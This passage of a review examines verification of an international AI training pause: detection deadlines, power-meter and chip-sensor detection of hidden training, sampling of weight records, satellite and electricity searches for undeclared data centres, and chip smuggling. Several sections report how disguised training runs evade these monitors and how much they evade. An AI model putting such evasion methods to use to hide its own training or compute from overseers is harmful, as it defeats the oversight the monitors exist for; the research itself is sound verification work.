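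A fixed deadline therefore stops being useful during the pause. Suppose the two countries set a goal of detecting violations within a year, and one of them cheats at month 12. Inspectors who discover this ten months later have met the goal, but the violator caught up more than a month before the discovery. The months in Gan's example come from an invented scenario, so they are not forecasts. The finding that the time shrinks is more reliable, because it requires only that a violator who waits has more computing power to use. N and s grow in the formula for T, while C stays the same. If algorithms also improve, C falls and the time shrinks faster.

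Gan also calculates how much monitoring is enough to deter a violation. With the gains and losses assumed in the example, a government would see no advantage in cheating if it had a 32% chance of being caught in time. Inspectors could achieve this with an average detection delay of 31 months, even though the violator needs only 12. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Inspectors would have to cut the average delay to about 5 months to reduce that to 10%. Weak monitoring may be enough if governments respond to incentives as the example assumes, but anyone who thinks a single violation could be catastrophic will want the stricter standard.

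### Goals for different kinds of compute

No published proposal appears to set goals like the IAEA's, with a separate period for each class of compute. The closest is a worked example in Shavit, in which inspectors aim for a 90% probability of detecting any training run above a given size within 30 days of its end. Like the IAEA's goals, this specifies an amount, a time and a probability. However, the 30 days begin only when the model is finished, and the calculation covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

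Shavit's method could also catch a run earlier. Each chip saves a record of the weights it is working on at random times, on average about every ten days, and inspectors collect the records from a sample of chips. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, they would aim to detect runs that had used only a fraction of the computing power the limit allows, and would take samples continually. This could work for a run lasting months. In a 7-hour run on 100,000 chips, about 2,900 chips would save a record, but inspectors would be unlikely to examine any of them before the run ended.

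Inspectors also have to check more chips as the limit falls. Shavit estimates that for an operator with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check 771 a year to meet the 30-day goal for runs of about 10^25 FLOP, and 24,300 a year for runs of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, starts with the time governments need. It proposes that an agreement should keep everyone at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, an idea modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That margin would determine the limit on capability and the number of chips anyone may hold. The author chose two to three years because estimates for AI are so uncertain, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

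This is a sensible way to choose a limit, but it may be too late to apply one chosen this way. The author thinks that fully automated AI research is only one or two years away at current rates, so governments would have to destroy some of the most capable existing models, probably including GPT-6. They would then face Barnett's problem of proving that no copies remain.

Other work has adapted the IAEA's tools for AI without adopting its deadlines. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and possible AI versions of them, such as a list of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates each tool on how soon it could be introduced, but not on how quickly it would reveal a violation. This matters because the IAEA draws its conclusions about each country roughly once a year, and a yearly hardware list could reveal missing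 chips long after a violator had used them.

The table below illustrates what detection goals might look like for each class of compute. Each goal is half the shortest time in which a violator could finish a model, rounded down and capped at one year. The other half is for the response. The large declared cluster has 100,000 H100-equivalents and the small one has 1,000, all installed and running. The stored chips are 10,000 H100-equivalents that a violator could install in 30 days. The undeclared site also has 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the violator needs six months to obtain them and prepare the building.

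| Class of compute | Closest nuclear category | Time to finish a 10^24 FLOP run | Detection goal | Time to finish a 10^26 FLOP run | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large declared cluster | Plutonium metal | 7 hours | 3 hours | 29 days | 2 weeks |
| Small declared cluster | Low enriched uranium | 29 days | 2 weeks | 8 years | 1 year |
| Stored chips | Irradiated fuel | 33 days | 2 weeks | 10 months | 5 months |
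| Undeclared site | None | 6 months | 3 months | 15 months | 7 months |

The nuclear categories match computing hardware only in how much work remains before either can be put to dangerous use. A large running cluster, like plutonium metal, is ready to use. A small cluster, like low enriched uranium, needs a long time to produce anything dangerous. Stored chips, like irradiated fuel, need an extra step first. The IAEA's old goals had no category for undeclared sites because they applied to material the agency already knew about.

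These goals are stricter than the IAEA's, which could be as long as the conversion time or longer. Stricter goals make sense for AI because governments cannot be sure of recovering every copy of a finished model.

Some of the goals would still not be strict enough. If the response takes 30 days, no alarm can come early enough under the lower limit at either declared cluster, or under the higher limit at the large one. Under the lower limit, if the chips come from storage, inspectors would have to raise the alarm within three days of the start of installation. The undeclared site seems to offer the most time, but only if inspectors notice the first purchase or the start of work on the building. If they miss the preparations, they have three days under the lower limit before the training run ends.

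Cochran proposed solving the same problem with plutonium metal by prohibiting an earlier step. MIRI's draft treaty does this for AI. It prohibits starting a training run above 10^22 FLOP without approval, and keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, even if the chips are idle. Inspectors can then raise the alarm when chips go missing or when they find an unregistered cluster, without waiting for evidence of training.

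## Detecting prohibited training in declared data centres

In a declared data centre the chips are registered and the operator is allowed to use them, so inspectors have to detect the prohibited training itself. Researchers have proposed checks that work at very different speeds. A power meter might raise an alarm within seconds or hours. Inspectors would need days or weeks to collect and examine records kept on chips. Re-running a sample of the operator's declared work might take longer, and inspection visits are slower still.

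Most of these ideas start from Shavit's 2023 design, in which inspectors examine a sample of the weight snapshots that chips save. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights, and governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock. If a snapshot does not come from a run the developer can account for, inspectors have evidence of a violation.

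The design depends on chips that their owner cannot tamper with. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough. They note that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory. They therefore describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to work if the others fail. One uses security features inside the chips, as Shavit does. Two use separate devices, one relying on network taps and the other on sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The last three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

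Separate devices can be added to existing data centres, and their makers can put security ahead of speed. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from its power use, but several have done so since.

### The rhythm of training in a building's power supply

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training with a single meter on a data centre's power supply. In each step of a large training run, the chips all compute at once and then exchange their results, drawing about 30% less power during the exchange. The steps repeat roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference should have no such rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

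The rhythm drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network can slow a chip for anything from seconds to hours. The team therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a moving signal. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 different frequencies, then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

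V = (sum of L along the path − λ × total change in frequency) / 36

L is the logarithm of the fluctuation's strength relative to the typical level in that frame, and λ is a penalty for changing frequency. A training run produces one strong fluctuation that the path can follow, so V is high. With inference, the best path only joins unrelated peaks. In one example that path scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

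The team tested this on simulated data centres in which either a large training run or inference used 90% of the AI power while several small training jobs ran in the background. They set the alarm level so that 1% of five-minute windows without the large run would trigger it. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the method detected every run with a steady or moderately drifting rhythm, and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

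The team also tried eight ways of disguising a run. Most barely worked. The exception was making the training steps extremely irregular, the strongest version of which hid 73% of five-minute windows. This did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computing. In experiments with a small language model, the strongest version needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, and a less effective version needed 267% more. Nobody has measured how much extra compute a large model would need.

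### From five-minute windows to a daily alarm

A day has 288 five-minute windows. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a data centre that obeys the rules would produce about three false alarms a day and more than a thousand a year. Inspectors could not treat each one as a suspected breach, so Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from many windows.

For each window, the test calculates p, the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and converts it to e = 1/(2√p). It multiplies the e values together over the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. For an innocent site, e averages 1, which limits the chance of ever reaching 1,000 to one in a thousand. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test gave three false alarms, close to that limit.

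This test detected 44% of the runs using the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It detected every run using the less effective disguise within six hours. Watching for longer would not catch every run, because in 25 of the 200 runs with the strongest disguise the evidence did not build up over time.

In the simulations, every run began when the test did. At an innocent site the product tends to shrink, so after months of uneventful monitoring a new run would take much longer to trigger an alarm. Inspectors would so have to restart the test regularly. If they restarted it daily, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm per site every three years.

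These delays are short enough for some of the deadlines worked out earlier. For a 10^24 FLOP run that takes 7 hours on 100,000 H100s, the illustrative goal was an alarm within 3 hours. An undisguised run would probably set one off in minutes. The strongest disguise would lengthen the run to about 13 hours, and inspectors would have roughly a 75% chance of detecting it by the halfway point. However, even a prompt alarm is useless if the response takes weeks.

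These results all depend on simulation. The model of training power uses published measurements, but the team built its own model of inference power and has not checked it against a real data centre. Companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. On one real A100 chip, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because a single chip has no others to exchange results with. The team expects a much clearer signal from thousands of chips working together and plans to test this.

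Harmless activity can also have a regular rhythm, such as the overnight processing of large batches of text, the work of servers that only read incoming prompts, and the operation of circuits that manage a chip's power. Inspectors could keep a list of known rhythms at each site, but they would need access to the equipment to compile it. Batteries that smooth the building's power use could erase the signal, and an operator may install them to help the electricity grid. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

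The method is also unproven for a run that uses a small part of a large site. The team detected every run in tests where training took as little as 20% of the AI load. They did not test a run on 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, which would take about 1% of the load.

### Sensors on individual chips

Measurements taken closer to the chips reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. A classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The most recognisable sign of training is a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

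The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four. The fourth disguise mixed small training updates into ordinary inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

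Chips already take some of the same measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, they identified training with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 3%. Five seconds of data worked almost as well as thirty. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads that the classifier had not been trained on.

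This approach costs almost nothing, but it requires readings that the operator cannot falsify. A cloud company can use it today to check its customers, because they do not control the hardware. The outside probe is better for a government checking another government's data centre. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for measurements that would still work if neither the chip nor the computer around it could be trusted. These measurements indicate that a chip is busy, but an inspector needs to know more than that.

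*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the fastest detection so far. Kimpson recorded the current one H200 drew during its declared work and flagged anything different, rather than building a classifier to recognise training. The monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

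One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to look for many chips raising alarms together, which a large training run should cause within seconds. But a harmless site-wide software update might do the same. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the chip served requests for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The true rate while serving requests could be as high as six an hour.

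The initial recording is the monitor's weakest point. If inspectors forget to record some of the declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and they can correct the mistake. If the operator includes training in the recording, the monitor may miss hidden training and show no sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and later run known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works.

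### How much work a power meter can miss

The sensors described so far are meant to recognise training. Inspectors could also check how much computing a site did by metering its energy use and comparing that with the energy its declared work should have needed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that this works poorly by itself because the energy per operation varies so much. On A100 chips it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format.

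Suppose inspectors know the format of the declared work. On the A100, 16-bit operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Inspectors have to allow for the higher figure. If the work really cost the lower one, the operator has energy left over for hidden operations, which can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each. When declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the leftover energy could pay for

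0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 0.90

of the chip's full capacity in hidden work. Uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a worst case, and no single workload may be able to reach it. In an actual experiment, the team hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work could have.

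Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by learning more about the site. The last column of the table illustrates how quickly a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 hidden operations if the same fractions applied to its chips at their 16-bit peak.

| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of capacity | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
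| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.4 hours |
| Also its energy cost, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 8 hours |
| Also that hidden work resembles AI workloads the team measured | 0.071 | 40 hours |
| Also that the chip was never cold and unused | 0.059 | 48 hours |

The second row requires a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock speed, which no one can yet obtain. Without that reading, re-running the work hardly helps, and the figure stays at about 1. If hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, as training usually does, the first two figures fall to 0.66 and 0.23. Even the last row would allow a run at MIRI's proposed limit every two days. Total energy is therefore a reasonable check for very large violations but a poor one for small ones, and inspectors would do better to look for the pattern of training as well.

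### Network traffic and job records

Training also leaves traces in network traffic. In the usual method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and exchange updates after every step. Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself, or roughly 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record a random sample of this traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared work.

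A network tap could work as quickly as a power meter, but nobody has published comparable tests of its speed. The most informative links run directly between chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware to fit a tap. Taps further away are easier to install but miss part of the traffic. Encryption can make the recordings useless unless the operator shares the key.

Cloud companies already keep simpler records, such as which customer used how many chips and for how long. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) shows how to use these records to detect a customer who splits a large run into smaller jobs. The companies would add up the computing power used by jobs that follow one another, and by jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. Customers have to request hardware in advance, so a regulator could learn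 of a suspicious job before it starts.

To enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of about 10^24 FLOP or more, accepting many unnecessary checks to miss fewer violations. With a limit of 10^24, the same ratio would mean examining jobs of 10^22 or more. Many more jobs would qualify, and many more companies could host them than the ten or fewer that Seferis and Fist assume. Their method also relies on honest cloud companies, so it suits a national regulator better than a treaty in which the government itself may be cheating.

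### Sampling the records kept on chips

Inspectors who collect weight snapshots cannot examine them all. If a fraction f of the records would reveal a violation, and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of sampling at least one record of the violation, inspectors need 299 records if the violation uses 1% of the site's computing and 2,995 if it uses 0.1%. They need about ten times as many records when the violation's share is a tenth as large.

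Inspectors must check more records if the limit on training is lower. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 36 random records from a year would be enough to detect a 10^26 FLOP run, which uses about 8% of the year's computing. For a 10^24 FLOP run, inspectors would need 3,744. These figures assume that inspectors judge every record correctly. If they recognised a violation only half the time, they would need roughly twice as many records. If they wrongly flagged 1% of innocent records, a sample of 3,744 would produce about 37 false alarms.

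To catch a violation in time, inspectors must sample records saved while it is under way. Suppose a violator runs 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 of the site's 100,000 chips over 29 days, and inspectors want to detect the run within two weeks. About 1% of the records saved during those weeks would come from the run, so examining 21 records a day would be enough. Sampling would still be too slow if the violator used all the chips and finished in 7 hours.

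A counter inside the chip could record operations directly, without sampling, but no version exists that inspectors could trust. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and another 4 years to get it into enough data centres. The shortest of those schedules is five and a half years. Over that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold, even if it fell only threefold a year.

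### Re-running declared work and visiting the site

A snapshot is useful only if inspectors can tell whether it belongs to the run the developer declared. They pick two successive saved versions of the model at random, repeat the training between them on their own chips, and check whether the result nearly matches the later version. For inference, they can repeat a random sample of requests. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small cluster that both governments have secured, so that inspectors cannot take the model away.

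The work is slow because repeating part of a run takes as much computing as that part took originally. Inspectors with 1,000 H100s would need 29 days to repeat 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run. Chips also introduce small random differences, which inspectors have to distinguish from signs of cheating. A developer might create a false training history that passes a simple comparison. One defence is to have the developer train on the data in a random order that inspectors can verify, since many known ways of faking a history depend on choosing the order.

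Inspectors still need to re-run a sample of the declared work, because a power meter cannot show that the work took place. An operator could claim to have spent a month serving customers while using the chips for something else. Inspectors also need to check that the declared work accounts for nearly all the chip time. Operators who use their chips inefficiently may look guilty in this check, and Baker and colleagues suggest giving them technical help.

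Visits are too infrequent to catch most training runs, but they make the faster checks harder to evade. Inspectors can examine the seals on a meter, look for a power cable or generator that bypasses it, and compare the building with its plans. They can also talk to staff. Published papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini credit between 287 and 1,254 contributors each, so an operator hiding a run of that kind would need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

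### Smaller runs and reinforcement learning

Baker and colleagues concede that devices outside the chips best suit agreements that can tolerate a large margin of error. They expect agreements to have that tolerance in their early stages, because dangerous training will need less compute over time while data centres keep growing. Later, a small violation may use less compute than the margin of error in the measurements.

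Smaller prohibited runs also look more like permitted ones. MIRI's draft treaty would let developers train below its limit, and their runs would produce the same rhythm in the power supply as prohibited ones. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify which run is producing a signal or how large that run is. Inspectors would also have to measure each run's total computation, which the meter does badly.

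Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model's attempts look like ordinary inference and the weights may change only occasionally. The power tracker searches for a cycle that repeats about once a second, so it could miss a run that spends minutes on attempts between updates. The chip-level studies by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson used other kinds of training, so they do not show whether a probe would recognise reinforcement learning. Re-running the training is also harder, because the model generates its own training data along the way and inspectors therefore cannot insist on a random data order fixed in advance.

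Kimpson's approach may be the most promising for such cases, because the monitor only has to detect that the chip is doing something the operator has not declared, without identifying it as reinforcement learning. But it would heavily burden honest operators. A company serving many models would have to declare and record every kind of work it does, and do so again whenever that work changed, whereas Kimpson tested one small model on one chip.

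## Finding undeclared data centres and untracked chips

Inspectors can use power meters and chip records only at sites they know about, so they first have to find the building or notice the chips on their way to it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to do this without the suspected country's consent. Governments can examine satellite images, electricity use, customs records and large payments, and encourage insiders to come forward. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such methods stop working below about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they think even a site with 100,000 could escape notice, though hiding one that large would be difficult.

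### Satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside, where a satellite can photograph it. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for three sizes of site. The last column is the estimated number of data centres worldwide that draw at least that much power.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size |
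|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

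The main evidence for the 10 MW limit is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on this one analysis, and that more effort or better images might reveal smaller sites. The sample of small sites is also tiny, and a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Because the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

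Wasil and colleagues thought infrared images were particularly promising because heat is hard to mask, but heat does not identify a data centre, since other buildings such as laundries also give it off. False alarms are another problem when searching a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings for every million scanned.

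Satellites give the earliest warning when a violator has to build something. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares images of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. An image from May 3, 2024 shows fenced construction yards more than five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.

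Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so inspectors who checked new images every month would have many chances to notice one before training began. They would also have to recognise it as a data centre. In May 2024 the Ajman site looked like any other building site, though the analyst knew what it would become. FAS focused on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW and noted that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no obvious features.

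### Electricity records

Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Analysts with a utility's records can look for that flat pattern. They may also be able to find a site before it starts running, because a utility normally has to arrange a connection for a new 10 MW customer in advance.

Like data centres, smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Electricity records can therefore give inspectors a list of sites to examine, but cannot show which of them train AI. If the search covered sites as small as 1 MW, the list would also include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. A 100-kilowatt site could go unnoticed among the millions of commercial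 electricity customers in the United States alone.

Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, which a cheating government can block. A site with its own generators does not appear in the utility's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power even a very large site in secret.

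Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent checks that work better together. They are right that a disguised building may still have an odd electricity bill. But both methods depend on how much power a site uses, so they become much less useful as sites shrink. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the country's airspace. Vibration sensors can help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can't help search a whole country.

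### Sales records and informants

Sales records can reveal chips in a site of any size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The buildings Epoch AI has located hold only about 15% of the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it searches using satellite images, building permits and company statements. The search concentrates on the largest sites, and Epoch AI acknowledged in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it could miss obscure sites below 100 MW, which together might hold a significant amount of computing power. A 100 MW site could power about 77,000 H100s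 at 1.3 kilowatts each.

Governments can also use customs and banking data. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for countries that import far more chips than their declared data centres need, and requiring banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. In principle, this could alert inspectors when a violator buys the chips, long before it trains anything.

Smuggling despite American export controls shows how much such checks can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). Public allegations, some of which may be false or overstated, cover nearly 300,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion. It chose that share partly by analogy with tax evasion and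 corporate fraud, and did not measure it.

One of the larger allegations comes from comparing the chips a company received with the chips found at its sites, much as nuclear inspectors account for material at a plant. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

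Investigators often discover diversion only after the chips have gone. As Epoch AI points out, catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, which makes it easier to detect smuggling than to intercept it. Late discovery helps in estimating how many chips are missing, but by then someone may already have trained a model on them.

Whistleblowers can also reveal a site of any size. Wasil and colleagues recommend financial rewards, legal protection and secure ways to report. They cite the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and gave $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, since a government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors. But inspectors can't predict when someone will decide to talk,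 so it would be hard to promise detection within a month by relying on whistleblowers.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

One of MIRI's researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape an international effort to register the world's chips. Some would be chips governments hid before the agreement, and others might be large numbers of gaming cards adapted for AI.

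In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate for a narrower case, in which China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, and both the diversion and the American effort to detect it are competent. The group estimated that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project expects inspectors to find most existing chips in enormous data centres and trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. It estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

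Koopmanschap and Barten get a rough upper limit from Epoch AI's figures. They think further work would identify the owners of many of the 4.5 million untraced chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The table illustrates what one violator could do with all the hidden chips in a single cluster. It applies the AI Futures Project's percentages to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

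| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher, low end | 10,000 | 289 days |
| AI Futures Project, 0.1% | 20,000 | 145 days |
| AI Futures Project, 1.4% | 280,000 | 10 days |
| MIRI researcher, high end | 500,000 | 6 days |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, upper limit | 1,000,000 | 3 days |

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, even the smallest of these clusters could finish a prohibited run in three days. The estimates are informed guesses, and members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about theirs. They expect the world's stock of AI chips to grow to about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. Their median estimate for a hidden project is then 1.5 million H100-equivalents, ignoring the chance that someone discovers it later.

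Under the project's plan, this matters less than the number might suggest, because developers continue to work openly with far more computing power, and a secret project with less than 1% of the world's chips falls behind. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to stay ahead of a cheat, but it doesn't help inspectors enforcing a fixed limit, for whom only the number of hidden chips matters. One of the project's authors thinks it very likely that someone would eventually detect a hidden project with around 500,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a week. In the project's scenario, governments become very confident that no hidden project of that size exists only by 2040, with the help of better lie detectors and other new technology.

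### How the chance of discovery falls

A simple model illustrates what better algorithms do to a search. Suppose that inspectors discover hidden sites at a rate proportional to their size, so that a site with N chips has a discovery rate of aN. A run of C operations lasts C/(N × s), where s is the speed of each chip. The chance of discovering the site before the run ends is then

1 − e^(−aN × C/(N × s)) = 1 − e^(−aC/s)

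A violator's chance of being discovered depends only on the total amount of computing they do. Doubling the number of chips makes them twice as easy to find, but halves the time they have to stay hidden.

Suppose inspectors now have a 95% chance of discovering a training run that produces a certain capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, their chance falls to 63% after one year, 28% after two and just over 10% after three. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, their chance is 26% after one year and 3% after two.

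The starting figure of 95% is invented, and proportionality is only a convenient first assumption. The next table shows how the results at a threefold rate change if discovery depends on the site's power use or on the number of people who know about it. The last column assumes that the run always takes the same time and that the number of people grows with the square root of the number of chips, so a site with a hundredth of the chips needs a tenth of the people.

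| Years from now | Discovery depends on chips | Discovery depends on power | Discovery depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 63% | 51% | 82% |
| 2 | 28% | 16% | 63% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 4% | 44% |

The chance of finding a project by its power use falls faster because new chips do about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. The chance of finding it through its people falls more slowly because even a small project needs some researchers and technicians. Meta's Llama 3 training gives an idea of the repair work: a run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 would have one every two days and a cluster of 290 about one a week, though not every interruption needs someone to visit the machines. The square root is a guess, but it seems safe to expect staff numbers to fall more slowly than chip numbers.

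None of the three columns is realistic for satellite images, because the chance of discovery drops suddenly as sites get smaller. If Clymer's result holds and the compute needed falls threefold a year, the 130 MW run in the earlier example would still be conspicuous after one year, but the classifier would probably miss it after two. The rule that the number of chips does not matter also fails when the chance of discovery drops suddenly. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s takes 100 days and draws about 38 MW. On 7,000 H100s, the same run takes about 14 months and draws 9 MW. The model gives both runs the same chance of discovery, but inspectors relying on satellites would probably find only the larger site.

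The model also leaves out the preparations, so it underestimates the chance of catching a violator who starts with nothing. In the earlier example, a violator prepares for 18 months before a 100-day run. If discovery is equally likely on every day of the project and the overall chance of discovery is 95%, inspectors would have a 37% chance if they searched only during the run and a 92% chance if they searched only during the preparations. But a violator who already has hidden chips and a suitable building may need very little preparation.

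Finally, the formula assumes that inspectors will find any site if they search for long enough. Some sites may be hidden so well that more time makes no difference. If one site in five were like that, the chance of discovery could never exceed 80%.

### Runs spread over many small sites

MIRI's draft treaty requires operators to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A violator could try to avoid registration by dividing a training run among many smaller clusters, each training on different data and exchanging updates with the others over the internet. Developers used to consider ordinary internet connections far too slow for this. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, described a Google DeepMind method that needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and pointed out that such methods undermine policies that rely on watching large data centres.

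The draft already prohibited networks of this kind, but inspectors would have had trouble proving that a small cluster belonged to one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks and a resulting change to the draft. Under the change, operators would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This mainly affects slower chips with a lot of memory. For example, an 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as an H100 but a little under a third of its speed. The old rule would have left a cluster of 50 A100s unregistered, while the new one would allow only 16 without registration.

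MIRI calculates that the change forces a violator to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model as large as the leading ones. These figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried.

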